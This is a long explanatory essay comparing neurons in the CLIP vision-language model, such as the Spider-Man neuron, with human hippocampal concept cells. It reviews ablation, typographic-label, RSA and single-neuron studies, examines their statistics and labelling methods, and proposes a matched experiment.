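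Later researchers worked with CLIP models that process images with a vision transformer. This network divides a picture into patches and uses attention heads, small components that each collect information from selected patches. *Dyslexify* (2025) reports that information about written words appears abruptly in the second half of the layers and that attention heads add it. Its method switches off selected heads to make the model less vulnerable to misleading labels.

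*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) leaves the heads in place but reduces their attention to the patches. Across five CLIP models, this improved the recognition of mislabelled objects by up to 46.9% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1%. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) found that similar changes also help larger models that answer questions about images and use CLIP to process them. CLIP can lose much of its response to print and still recognize objects almost as well, so the two abilities depend partly on different components.

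### Removing neurons

Removing a neuron from CLIP is easier than interpreting the result because, as Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) point out in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, many neurons carry similar information and later layers can compensate for a missing one. They studied ViT-B-32, a transformer version of CLIP whose neurons are units inside a layer, whereas those in RN50x4 are whole channels.

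They therefore isolated one route by which a neuron affects the output. In a simplified form, its second-order effect on image I is

φ(I) = Σ_h Σ_i p_i(I) × a_i^h(I) × d_h

where p_i is the neuron's activation at patch i, a_i^h is the attention that a later head h pays to this patch, and d_h is a fixed direction in the space where CLIP compares images with captions. A neuron can be very active and still have little effect if no later head attends to the patches where it is active.

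The researchers replaced the activations of all layer 9 neurons with average values and let the later layers respond as usual. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 52.3%. When they replaced only the second-order effects, accuracy fell to 29.6%. They attribute the smaller drop in the first case to compensation by the later layers. Any single neuron's second-order effect was significant for less than 2% of images.

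Gandelsman and colleagues also used their descriptions of the neurons to make pictures that mislead CLIP. Some neurons contribute to unrelated concepts, such as yachts and convertible cars. To make CLIP choose a wrong answer, the researchers found concepts that shared neurons with that answer and had an image generator add them to the picture. On average, CLIP chose "deer" over "dog" for 22.7 out of 100 pictures of dogs, compared with 0.3 when they chose the neurons at random. For other pairs of categories, the method succeeded with 5 to 8 pictures in 100, so the descriptions capture real influences on CLIP's answers but predict only a small share of its errors.

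Other researchers intervene on the units of a sparse autoencoder instead of the original neurons. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) does this in every layer of ViT-B-32. According to *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), amplifying such units raised accuracy on a set of small photographs by 1.62% in one CLIP model and 2.85% in another. The paper also found that replacing CLIP's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction usually lowered accuracy. The autoencoder's errors can therefore cause part of the change seen after an intervention.

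The last convolutional layer of RN50x4 is a simpler case, because only the pooling and the comparison with the caption come after it. Setting neuron 244 to zero would remove its term from the score, and no later layers could compensate. The resulting drop in the score for captions about Spider-Man would be easy to measure separately for photographs, drawings and printed words.

Nobody has silenced a chosen concept cell in a human. Operations such as H.M.'s destroy the cells along with the surrounding tissue, so they show what the region is needed for but not what a cell that responds to one particular person contributes. Silencing a single cell would probably have no noticeable effect. If a picture activates about 5 million cells, as the estimates of sparseness suggest, researchers would have to find and silence a large share of them, then test whether the patient could still recognize the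 person and remember meeting them.

In mice, researchers can control groups of cells with light. One such experiment weakened a brain rhythm during REM sleep and impaired the animals' memory, but it did not target cells that respond to particular things. In humans, the evidence for what concept cells do is still correlational.

### Recognition against memory

A patient with MTL damage could presumably do much of what CLIP does. CLIP matches captions to pictures, and such patients can still recognize faces they knew before the damage. They can no longer remember what happened yesterday, but CLIP never had that ability. The Spider-Man neuron and the Halle Berry cell therefore seem to belong to different stages. CLIP uses the neuron to reach its answer, whereas the human cell fires after the person has recognized the picture.

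The anterior (front) temporal lobe may be a better counterpart for CLIP's neurons in this respect. In the account Arruda and Quian Quiroga favour, it combines what a person sees, hears and reads into general concepts. In semantic dementia, a disease that damages this region, patients gradually lose knowledge of what things are, while their memory for events stays relatively intact. But researchers have recorded few single neurons there, so nobody knows whether it contains cells that respond like neuron 244.

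CLIP's neurons also cannot do what the tie cell did. For example, showing CLIP a picture of Spider-Man cannot make its Spider-Man neuron respond to a photograph of a footballer shown next.

The two kinds of response still have somewhat similar uses. A photograph, a drawing and a printed word can all activate the Spider-Man neuron and so raise the score of the same caption. In a person, a face, a name or a pronoun can activate the same cells and bring up the same memories. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* proposes that concept cells are pointers, which contain few details themselves but connect to the areas of the cortex where the details are stored. The activation of CLIP's neuron is instead part of the description of the picture that CLIP compares with the caption, and the neuron has no separate store of details to point to.

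## Whether multimodal models predict activity in the hippocampus

Neuron 244 and the Halle Berry cell are two hand-picked examples, so their similarity is only weak evidence about the systems they come from. A broader test is to show people and networks the same pictures and check whether the activity of a whole network predicts the activity of a brain region. Most such studies measure brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The scanner produces one value for each voxel, a small block of tissue.

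### Comparing distances between pictures

No voxel corresponds to a particular CLIP channel, so researchers cannot match them one by one. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced in 2008, gets around this by comparing distances between pictures. A common measure of the distance between pictures i and j is

d_ij = 1 − r(x_i, x_j)

where x_i is the list of responses to picture i, with one number per voxel or per channel, and r is the correlation. The distance is 0 if the two pictures produce the same pattern of responses and about 1 if the patterns are unrelated.

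Suppose a brain region produces these distances between four pictures (all figures are invented):

| Brain region | Swan | Airplane | Helicopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Swan | | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Airplane | | | 0.3 |

A network that processes the same pictures produces these:

| Network | Swan | Airplane | Helicopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Swan | | 0.3 | 0.7 |
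| Airplane | | | 0.3 |

The tables differ most on the swan and the airplane, which the network represents as similar, perhaps because both are white with outstretched wings. The last step, correlating the six distances in the first table with the six in the second, gives 0.84. The tables can be compared even though one may come from 30 voxels and the other from 2,000 channels, because both have one entry for each pair of pictures.

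RSA does not depend on which unit responds to what. If a rotation spread CLIP's response to Spider-Man over hundreds of channels, the Euclidean distances between pictures would not change. A high score can therefore be evidence that CLIP and the hippocampus represent the same things as similar, but it cannot show that either has a single neuron for one of them.

### Five people and fifty pictures

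In *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022), Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues tested whether CLIP explains hippocampal activity better than networks trained on images or text alone. They used public fMRI data from five healthy people, who saw 50 pictures of objects 35 times each and pressed a button when the same picture appeared twice in a row. One of the researchers, Leila Reddy, had also co-authored the 2005 paper on the Halle Berry cell.

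The comparison covered 15 networks:

| Group | Networks | What they learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal | CLIP, TSM, VirTex, ICMLM | images with captions; for TSM, video with sound and text |
| Vision only | eight networks, including a standard ResNet | ImageNet, a larger version of it, or altered copies of its images |
| Language only | GPT-2, BERT, CLIP's text side | text; for CLIP's text side, captions paired with images |

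All the networks that processed pictures had the same basic design, ResNet50, so the CLIP model was RN50, a smaller relative of the one that contains neuron 244. The language networks received the words "a photo of" and the name of the object.

The researchers first calculated a noise ceiling, defined as the average correlation between different people's tables of distances. If people's tables have nothing in common, no network can match them all. The ceiling was between 0.2 and 0.6 in the more visual regions but −0.012 in the hippocampus, where people's tables showed no agreement.

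Choksi and colleagues suspected that few hippocampal voxels respond to pictures, since only about 5% of the neurons recorded there are concept cells. They ranked the voxels by their strongest response to any of the 50 pictures and recalculated the ceiling for different numbers of top voxels. The ceiling peaked at about 30 voxels and then dropped sharply, while the ceiling for randomly chosen voxels stayed near zero. The main analysis used the top 30 voxels in each region.

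With these voxels, the multimodal networks as a group matched the hippocampus significantly better than the vision-only and language-only networks. They also reached the noise ceiling, which no group did in any other region. But CLIP alone did not differ significantly from the standard ResNet. The overall pattern held when the researchers used other distance measures and when they chose the voxels in the other regions by a fixed threshold.

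The researchers first presented the work at a workshop in 2021. The journal version is only five pages long, and its abstract gives the same conclusion in almost the same words.

### What the thirty voxels can show

The lack of a significant difference between CLIP and ResNet is not evidence that they perform equally well. The researchers compared them with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on five people, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of which network does better in each person. Even if CLIP had matched the hippocampus better in all five, the two-sided p-value would have been 2/32, or 0.0625. The test could have reached the usual 5% level only if it had been one-sided, testing only for an advantage of CLIP.

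The group comparison has the opposite weakness, in that it probably understates the uncertainty. It used Welch's t-test, which assumes that the values are independent, but they all came from the same five brains and 50 pictures. Several of the vision-only networks were also variants of one another, including three that differ mainly in how strongly the developers distorted the training images.

Choksi and colleagues argue that choosing 30 voxels did not favour any network, because they based the choice only on the brain data. That is right, but a ceiling that rises and falls with the number of voxels can peak by chance, and five people provide only ten pairs to average. The researchers would have needed to confirm the number in other people.

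They also conclude that the multimodal networks explained all the explainable variation in the hippocampus, but this doesn't follow from their definition of the ceiling. Suppose each person's table is a pattern that everyone shares plus random noise, and two people's tables correlate at 0.1. A network that captured the shared pattern perfectly would correlate with each person's table at √0.1, or about 0.32. A network that correlated with each table at only 0.1 would account for a tenth of the variation in the shared pattern.

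Even a firm result would not be evidence about concept cells. Arruda and Quian Quiroga point out that neighbouring MTL neurons usually respond to unrelated things, so methods that measure whole populations do not detect their selectivity. If a voxel contains 300,000 neurons and each picture activates a randomly scattered 0.54% of them, each picture would activate about 1,620 neurons, give or take 40, and the voxel would respond almost equally to every picture. The small differences would vary randomly from person to person, so they could not make different people's tables agree. If the agreement in the 30 voxels is real, it probably comes from something coarser, such as clusters of neurons that respond more to animals than to tools.

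The scanner can detect some specific content in the hippocampus, though. *The human hippocampus supports auditory coding and multisensory integration* compared patterns of activity for films that people only saw, only heard, or saw and heard together. According to the commentary *Understanding the role of the hippocampus in representing multimodal stimuli*, the patterns carried information about all three kinds of film, and more when the sound and picture belonged together. The study didn't test an artificial network, but its design has an advantage over that of Choksi and colleagues, whose participants saw only pictures. Responses to pictures alone cannot show whether a region responds to the same thing in another form.

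The multimodal networks also had an advantage in the fusiform region, a visual area outside the MTL. Their advantage was therefore not specific to the MTL, where researchers have found concept cells.

### Networks that learned from the same images

CLIP and a standard ResNet differ in their training images as well as in the use of captions. According to *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, ImageNet networks learned from 1.1 million images, a tiny fraction of CLIP's training set, so CLIP could do better because it trained on more images. The number of images is unlikely to explain everything Choksi and colleagues found, because VirTex and ICMLM learned from a set far smaller than CLIP's. But that set consists of everyday scenes, whereas ImageNet pictures tend to show one main object, so the kind of image could still matter.

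Facebook's SLIP models allow a fairer comparison because they share a design and a set of about 15 million captioned images. The SimCLR version ignores the captions and learns to recognize altered copies of the same image, another version trains like CLIP, and a third, SLIP-Combo, combines the two methods. *The perceptual primacy of feeling* reports that the models trained with captions still predicted people's emotional reactions to pictures better, but those reactions were measured by ratings, not brain responses.

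*Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024) applied the SLIP models to recordings from inside the brain. Seven epilepsy patients aged 4 to 19 watched a feature film while 1,090 electrodes recorded the summed activity of nearby cells. The researchers took the film frames closest to the start of each spoken word and, separately, the frames at each scene cut. They used ridge regression instead of RSA, predicting each electrode's signal from a weighted sum of a network's features. They fitted the weights on part of the film and tested the predictions on another part.

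SLIP-Combo predicted the signal significantly better than the SimCLR version at 218 electrodes for the spoken words and 73 for the scene cuts. The average gains in correlation were modest, at 0.046 and 0.024 respectively. They are still better evidence for the effect of captions than any comparison between CLIP and an ImageNet network, because SLIP-Combo and the SimCLR version had learned from the same images and processed the same frames.

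Only 28 electrodes favoured SLIP-Combo in both analyses, no more than chance would produce. If the 218 electrodes from one analysis and the 73 from the other had been picked at random from the 498 that had earlier shown a measurable signal, about 32 would have been in both groups. The study therefore gives little reason to think that particular sites favour the captioned model regardless of which frames researchers use.

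The sites where multimodal networks did best clustered around the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, with others in the frontal lobe. The paper does not name the hippocampus among these regions. These results support the idea that training with captions makes a network's features more brain-like, but the benefit appears mainly in the cortex.

Comparisons with the visual cortex are less clear. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) found two versions of CLIP among the networks that best matched fMRI responses in human visual areas. But other networks, including VGG-Transformer, matched those responses about equally well despite having very different training data, objectives and designs. The paper concludes that such rankings can hardly distinguish between models. A good score for CLIP is therefore weak evidence that the brain works like CLIP in particular.

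Captions might also help for reasons that have little to do with language. *Language modulates vision* (2025) gives the example of a hammer and a hand, which appear together both in text and in the actions people see. Captions could teach a network such relations even if the brain learned them by sight. In support, the paper cites work in which networks trained only on text predicted activity in a human visual area about as well as vision networks did.

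How well a network matches brain activity also depends on the part of the cortex. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared 31 networks with fMRI responses to photographs of scenes. Vision networks better matched early visual areas and a region on the underside of the brain, while language networks, which received only captions of the photographs, better matched a region on the side. For networks that process only words, *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) cites earlier studies with opposite results. In one, training with images improved the match to brain activity, and in another, language-only models did better.

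### Electrodes and single neurons in the MTL

*Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features* (Wang, Brunner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to concept cells. Twenty epilepsy patients looked at 500 pictures from 50 categories, such as cats, mopeds and ferns, while electrodes recorded from many parts of the brain. In the MTL (here, the amygdala and hippocampus), 285 recording sites responded to pictures. The researchers also recorded 1,237 single neurons from 15 patients, some of whom had taken part in the first experiment.

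The study compared the responses with three kinds of features: visual, semantic and memorability. The visual features came from ResNet-101, a network that sorts pictures into categories. For the semantic features, a network called ALBEF wrote a description of each picture, and a language model turned the description into a list of numbers. The memorability features came from a network trained to predict how well people remember a picture. The study did not use CLIP, whose image encoder represents both what a picture looks like and what a sentence about it means. The study's visual and semantic features represent these separately.

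For each kind of feature, the researchers counted the sites, voxels or neurons that it fitted better than chance. For RSA, they expected about 5% to pass by luck. They repeated the test on fMRI data from eight healthy people and on neurons recorded while people viewed a second set of 500 pictures. The table shows the results for visual and semantic features.

| MTL recording | Method | Visual features | Semantic features |
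|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode sites | RSA | no significant excess | 10.9% |
| Electrode sites | linear regression | 17.9% | 13.3% |
| fMRI voxels | linear regression | fewer voxels | more voxels |
| Single neurons, first set | RSA | no excess reported | 10.2% |
| Single neurons, second set | RSA | no excess reported | 9.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the MTL responds more to meaning than to appearance. Most rows support this, but the regression on the electrode sites suggests the opposite, possibly because RSA gives every feature a fixed influence on the distances, while regression can pick out the few visual features that a site responds to. ResNet's features may therefore include the ones needed to predict an MTL site's activity, even though the overall pattern of similarities in the network differs from the brain's.

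The evidence from single neurons is limited. The percentage for the first set corresponds to 12 of about 118 neurons, compared with about six expected by chance. For the second set, it corresponds to five of about 53, compared with between two and three expected by chance. Each picture appeared only once, apart from occasional repeats that the researchers excluded, so each neuron's response to a picture comes from a single presentation.

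RSA is also poorly suited to concept cells. For a single neuron, the distance between two pictures is just the difference in its firing rate. Suppose a cell fires strongly for the ten pictures in one category and is silent for the other 490. Only 4,900 of the 124,750 pairs of pictures, or 4%, have a distance above zero, and every other pair, such as a cat and a moped, has a distance of zero. The cell's table of distances would therefore correlate only weakly with any network's, however precisely the cell responds to its preferred category. A neuron that fires a little more for animals than for plants and least for tools could easily score higher.

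No published study appears to have compared individual CLIP neurons with concept cells on the same pictures. Cao and colleagues did something similar when they used a face network to map the responses of single cells, but that network was trained only on photographs. A rough first comparison would not require new patients, since CLIP could process the 500 pictures that Wang and colleagues used. However, those pictures show things like mopeds and ferns, so they would probably activate few of the cells that respond to relatives and film stars.

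## How strong the evidence is on each side

The human evidence is weakest in its sampling. Neuroscientists use a statistical test of a unit's firing to decide whether it is a concept cell, but they can test only the few neurons near their electrodes. In CLIP, researchers can inspect every neuron with millions of images. The labels are the weakest part of the CLIP evidence, because researchers have mostly named neurons after looking at the images that activate them most.

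### What the electrodes reach

The 2005 findings come from eight people aged 17 to 47, all with epilepsy that drugs could not control. Some of the recorded tissue may have been diseased, although Rey and colleagues note that usually only a few of the electrode sites turn out to be involved in the seizures. The 993 units may also not all be independent, because the electrodes stayed in place for seven to ten days and the researchers could have recorded the same neuron in more than one of the 21 sessions.

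The share of responsive units, 13%, is probably too high for the MTL as a whole because of two biases. Quian Quiroga and colleagues chose some of the pictures after interviewing the patient, and cells respond most to familiar subjects. The researchers also could not count neurons that stayed silent for the whole session. But neither bias can make a cell that responds to everyone look selective.

The two-session design also protects against chance findings. If researchers search many units for a response to one picture, some of the responses they find will be accidents, which are unlikely to recur in a later session with new pictures. Rey and colleagues describe a hippocampal unit that responded to the Taj Mahal in six presentations and again five hours later, when the patient saw the picture 25 times among 13 others.

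They also describe an experiment in which patients saw an equal blend of two pictures on a screen. For each picture, the researchers had found a neuron that responded to it. Patients could change the firing of these neurons by thinking of one picture, which made that picture clearer and the other fainter. This could hardly have worked if the neurons' selectivity had been an artefact of the analysis.

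Studies define a response differently. Rey and colleagues lowered the threshold from the five standard deviations used in 2005 to four and counted spikes in an earlier, shorter window, but they also required the firing rate to stay high for at least 100 milliseconds. Such choices could in principle favour a desired result, but the method made little difference to the test of invariance, at least. Quian Quiroga and colleagues found 51 invariant units with their main method, 55 when they analysed single presentations instead of medians, and 49 with an analysis of variance.

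### How many neurons would pass by chance

The 2005 experiment tested 993 units with about 89 pictures per session, which makes roughly 88,000 comparisons, so some responses could pass even a strict threshold by chance. Requiring a median of at least two spikes makes this rare. If spikes came at random times, and every unit had the resting rate at which chance responses are most likely, the 88,000 comparisons would produce about one false response in total. Real neurons fire in bursts, which raises this number, but it would have to be about a hundred times higher to account for the 132 responsive units.

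The next step was the test of invariance, in which a unit had to separate one person's pictures from the rest better than 99 random sets of pictures did. If all 132 responsive units had been indifferent to the person, the expected number of false positives would have been

132 × 0.01 ≈ 1.3

The researchers found 51 units that passed the test. The estimate of 1.3 false positives is too low, because they ran the test only for people whose pictures had already drawn a response, and they included those pictures in the score. If a unit responds at random but one picture of the person happens to draw the strongest response of all, its chance of beating all 99 random sets is about 4% with seven pictures of the person and about 7% with three. This would give between five and nine false positives. Some units responded to pictures of several people and so had several chances to pass, but even twice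 as many false positives would leave most of the 51 unexplained.

Eight of the 51 units responded to two people, or to a person and an object. Six of these eight were multi-units, so some of them may have been two neurons that each responded to one subject.

The same test would be much less convincing if researchers ran it on CLIP. For a single person, such as Halle Berry, the number of neurons in the last convolutional layer that would pass by chance is

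2,560 × 0.01 ≈ 26

About 26 neurons would pass by chance for one person or thing, and about 358 for the 14 in a typical patient's testing session, so finding one "Halle Berry neuron" this way would not be unusual. A stricter threshold would help. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5% for one person or thing, each neuron would have to pass at a level of about 1 in 51,000, which requires tens of thousands of random sets instead of 99. It is simpler to retest the neurons that pass on new pictures. On average, only about 0.26 of the 26 would pass again by chance.

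Goh and colleagues started from neurons and looked for subjects that fitted them, so they didn't run this test. The great majority of the images that most strongly activate the Trump neuron relate to Trump, which chance cannot explain. But a search through thousands of neurons will turn up the most striking ones, which may not be typical.

### Labels given by eye

Goh and colleagues hand-picked the neurons in their overview from four CLIP models and labelled each one after looking at hundreds of stimuli. In a note, they openly describe their examples of the captions that best match the emotion neurons as "cherry picked from a set of 28".

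Their sample of 50 neurons is the best safeguard against this kind of selection. They judged 38 of the 50, or 76%, to be interpretable. The 95% confidence interval follows from the usual formula:

0.76 ± 1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / 50) = 0.64 to 0.88

For the whole layer, this means between about 1,640 and 2,250 interpretable neurons. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the judgement of the labellers, who might have been too generous with all 50. "Interpretable" is also a much weaker criterion than "similar to a concept cell", because the researchers' families of neurons include detectors for colours, watermarks and drawing styles. The researchers do not report how many of the 50 responded to the same subject in photographs, drawings and words.

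Goh and colleagues used blind labelling for the Trump neuron and two others. Nick Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images, according to the paper's list of contributions. Blind labelling rules out one kind of bias, but the labeller also chose the categories, guided by what the team already believed about the neuron. Goh and colleagues report no second person checking the labels. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) later had 16 outside participants judge units as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable, to reduce the influence of the authors' expectations.

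### Whether top images and feature visualizations predict anything

If people understand a neuron from the images that activate it most, they should be able to predict how it will respond to other images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) tested this in two experiments with 10 and 23 participants. Participants chose which of two photographs had the higher activation. They were more accurate, faster and more confident when they had studied natural images instead of feature visualizations.

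In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel extended the test to 767 units in nine networks, two of them versions of CLIP. More than 1,900 people took part online. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two further photographs also activated it strongly. Participants were right about 80% of the time when the examples were natural images, compared with 50% for guessing, and the networks differed little. They did worse with feature visualizations for every network.

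In this version, the two photographs were the ones in ImageNet that activated the unit most and least. The researchers then repeated the experiment for CLIP's ResNet-50 and an ordinary ResNet-50 with less extreme photographs. At the first step, the more activating photograph came from around the 99th percentile, so it still activated the unit more than almost all others. Even at this first step, accuracy fell sharply, and with feature visualizations it was close to chance. Units that were easy to predict with the most extreme photographs were not reliably easier to predict at the next level.

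This result is a reason for caution about labels based on top images, because a label can fit the strongest activations and still be a poor guide to the weaker ones. But the test is not entirely fair to neurons like 244, because ImageNet sorts photographs by object rather than by person and so contains few pictures that would reveal a neuron for a celebrity. The participants also saw no word lists. In both CLIP models, units in later layers were easier to predict than those in early ones, and Goh and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer.

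Another weakness of feature visualizations is that they can activate a unit for reasons that do not apply to photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) found that, for units in the last layer of Inception v1, the network processes these synthetic images along very different paths from natural ones. In an experiment with 174 participants, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that both the visualization method and the network affected how well people could tell which of two versions of a photograph a unit would respond to more.

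Goh and colleagues also developed and used faceted feature visualization, which steers the optimization towards a theme such as faces or text. It can show what sort of face activates a neuron, but it is poor evidence that faces are important for activating that neuron, because the researchers chose the theme in advance.

A more recent study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), suggests that CLIP is not especially easy to interpret. It analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people who had to predict where in a new image a unit would be active, or describe what the unit represented. The units came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. CLIP and three other models trained on very large datasets were consistently harder to interpret than conventionally trained networks of the same size. A model's performance on other tasks made no difference to how easy it was to interpret.

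### One unit, several verdicts

Even if everyone agrees on a label, it may fit badly. Bowers, the defender of localism, is a co-author of a study that applied several measures of selectivity to the same artificial units. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, used AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, and the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. One unit seemed to detect monarch butterflies:

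| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of monarchs among the 60 most activating photographs | 98% |
| Difference between the average activations for monarchs and for everything else, divided by their sum | 0.92 |
| Share of all 1,241 monarch photographs that are among the top 60 | 5% |
| Share of monarch photographs with zero activation | 5.8% |
| Hit rate minus false-alarm rate at the best threshold | 0.82 |
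| Share of photographs above that threshold that do not show monarchs | about 99% |

The last two rows are consistent because monarchs are rare in the collection. If a tenth of the other photographs exceeded the threshold, they would outnumber all the monarchs by 58 to 1. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to features that monarchs often have, and that it should not be called a butterfly detector. Earlier, Bowers and others found units perfectly selective for a letter or word, but only in small networks that had to remember several words at once.

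The first row gives the unit's precision, which Goh and colleagues also measured for the Trump neuron. The monarch unit shows that a unit can have high precision and still miss 95% of the pictures of its subject.

The measure used for human cells can overstate selectivity just as much. A hit rate that exceeds the false-alarm rate by 0.82 implies a ROC area of at least 0.82, and of about 0.91 or more if the curve has its usual shape. The lowest score among the units classed as invariant in 2005 was 0.76, so a monarch unit would probably count as invariant if it were found in a patient's hippocampus.

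The Jennifer Aniston unit did better, with a perfect score that meets even the strict localist standard. But the test included only 80 other pictures, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 4%. If one in a thousand of the things a patient sees were Jennifer Aniston, a cell with that rate would respond to other things about 40 times for every time it responded to her.

Gale and colleagues also tested feature visualizations by showing volunteers a panel of 100 synthetic images for each of 3,299 units and asking whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59% of the units in the output layer, but for fewer than 5% of the units in the two hidden layers tested. For one hidden unit, everyone saw an object and labelled it "dogs". The photograph that activated the unit most did show a dog, but the category with the highest average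 activation was "monitor".

This figure of under 5% is far below the 76% that Goh and colleagues report, but the two measure different things. The volunteers saw only synthetic images and had to name a concrete object, while Goh and colleagues also looked at photographs and words and accepted abstract themes. The networks also differed, and nobody has reported both figures for the same layer of CLIP.

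### Automated labels

Careful labelling by hand is too slow for thousands of neurons, so researchers have automated it. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A language model writes a description of a unit from examples that activate it, a model then uses the description to predict the unit's activity on other examples, and the score is the accuracy of these predictions. In the first version, GPT-4 simulated the activations. A later version uses cheaper models and the simpler task of detecting which examples activate the unit, and it costs about 150 times less.

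Human checks have also become cheaper. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that better methods cut the estimated cost of a large crowdsourced study from $108,000 to $720. The paper compared five automated methods for describing neurons in vision networks and found that Linear Explanations was clearly the most accurate.

Scores from two studies still may not be comparable, because studies use different measures. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) lists these measures, which include precision, recall, correlation and the area under the ROC curve. A label can do very well on precision and badly on recall, as in the case of the monarch unit.

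*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) comes close to a proper test on new images. The language model GPT-5.6-Terra receives example images or a description of a unit and predicts which of two images activates the unit more. For every combination of dataset and image encoder, the benchmark covers 1,000 units of a sparse autoencoder, with five pairs of images per unit. The researchers draw these units at random after removing those that are almost never active. This filter is sensible for a general benchmark, but it would tend to exclude a unit that responds to one rarely photographed person.

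### Whether the neuron is the right unit

Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes the network encodes each feature in a single unit. Participants did better than chance, which fits this assumption but does not rule out other codes. A network might instead represent a subject by a direction, a particular mixture of many neurons.

Sparse autoencoders are a way of looking for such directions. In a common form, the autoencoder turns a list of activations x into a longer list f, from which it reconstructs x:

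f = max(0, Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_k f_k

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second penalizes activity, so only a few entries of f are active for any picture. Each entry has its own direction, a column of D. Researchers then label these entries much as they label neurons.

Some of the resulting units look very similar to those in this comparison. In 2024, Anthropic reported a unit in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge and to text about it in several languages. This unit is closer to the Oprah Winfrey neuron than anything on CLIP's image side, because either a picture or a typed name can activate it. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026), which uses a related method to separate the concepts in vision-language models, reports a unit for "grandfather", presumably for grandfathers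 in general rather than a particular person.

The evidence for these labels shares many weaknesses with the evidence for CLIP's neurons. The "grandfather" label comes with the images that activate the unit most. In one of the paper's three user studies, 23 participants said which of two lists of concepts they preferred as an explanation of an image, which does not test whether the explanation is right. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) had people predict activations, but the test began with 21 participants and covered two units, one for bare tree branches and one for water.

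It is also unclear whether these units are any more basic than neurons. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports "hidden polysemanticity and redundancy" in its subtitle, meaning that units can still mix several concepts or duplicate one another. The researcher chooses the number of units, which affects how finely the autoencoder can divide a subject. Feucht and Bau describe a similar problem with neurons in language models. A small model may have one neuron for capital letters, while a larger one may have separate neurons for acronyms, constants in code and shouting on the internet. A researcher who looks only for "capital letters" might wrongly conclude that the larger model represents them less clearly.

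Concept cells may also be parts of a larger unit. Rey and colleagues describe a concept as an assembly of cells. A picture, a written name and a spoken name each activate a different part of the assembly, which then activates the rest. If the assembly is the real unit, its counterpart in CLIP may be a direction rather than neuron 244.

Researchers cannot yet look for such directions in the MTL as they do in CLIP. A session provides about 47 units and 89 pictures, so an autoencoder could find many sets of directions that fit the data equally well, and researchers would have no way to choose between them. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) offers a partial solution by automating the choice between two images. A program measures how similar each image is to those that activate a unit most. Researchers can then score any mixture of neurons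 as easily as a single one, without recruiting participants each time, but this cannot make up for the neurons that the electrodes miss.

Researchers almost have to study single neurons in patients, while in CLIP they choose to. The similarity between CLIP's neurons and concept cells could arise partly because researchers looked for single neurons in both.

### A matched experiment

A direct test would use the same pictures and the same criterion for patients and CLIP. It would begin with a normal screening session of about 90 pictures, limited to public figures and landmarks that the patient recognizes and that CLIP matches with the right caption. Relatives would need a separate experiment. The researchers would choose each neuron's preferred person or landmark from these pictures alone and would not use the pictures again.

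The testing session would cover three subjects. For each, the patient would see:

- six new pictures, including drawings, and the written name;
- five strangers, or unfamiliar buildings, that look like the subject;
- five people or places that the patient associates with the subject but that look different.

Thirty unrelated pictures and names, with some names spelled like the subjects' names, would bring the total to 81. Showing each one six times would fit into half an hour. CLIP would process the same 81 images once. Its response would be the channel's value after the network pools across positions in the picture, with negative values set to zero.

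For each neuron and each group of distractors, the researchers would compute the ROC area for the new pictures of the preferred subject against the distractors. This score depends only on how the responses rank, so it avoids the problem of comparing the size of spikes with that of activations. They would score the written name separately. If a neuron responded more to all six new pictures than to all five lookalikes, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 462, so a single neuron could pass at the 1% level.

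The researchers would also have to sample neurons in the same way from CLIP and the patient. For each session, they would draw as many neurons at random from CLIP's layer as they had recorded in the patient, and repeat the draw many times. A search of the whole layer would be a separate analysis, because it would compare the best of 2,560 neurons with the few that the wires happened to reach. They should also run the same test on the units of a sparse autoencoder.

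The researchers should fix the interpretation before they collect the data:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| In both systems, a similar share of randomly drawn neurons separates the subject's new pictures and name from lookalikes and from most associates | strong evidence for likeness |
| CLIP's neurons respond to most associates, and the human cells to few | evidence against likeness, since CLIP's neurons would represent topics |
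| The human cells reject lookalikes, and CLIP's neurons do not | evidence against likeness, since CLIP's neurons would depend on appearance |
| Neither rejects lookalikes | evidence for likeness, but as visual neurons and not as concept cells |
| Suitable CLIP neurons turn up in a search of the whole layer but hardly ever in random draws, unlike the human cells | a likeness between selected examples, not between the two populations |
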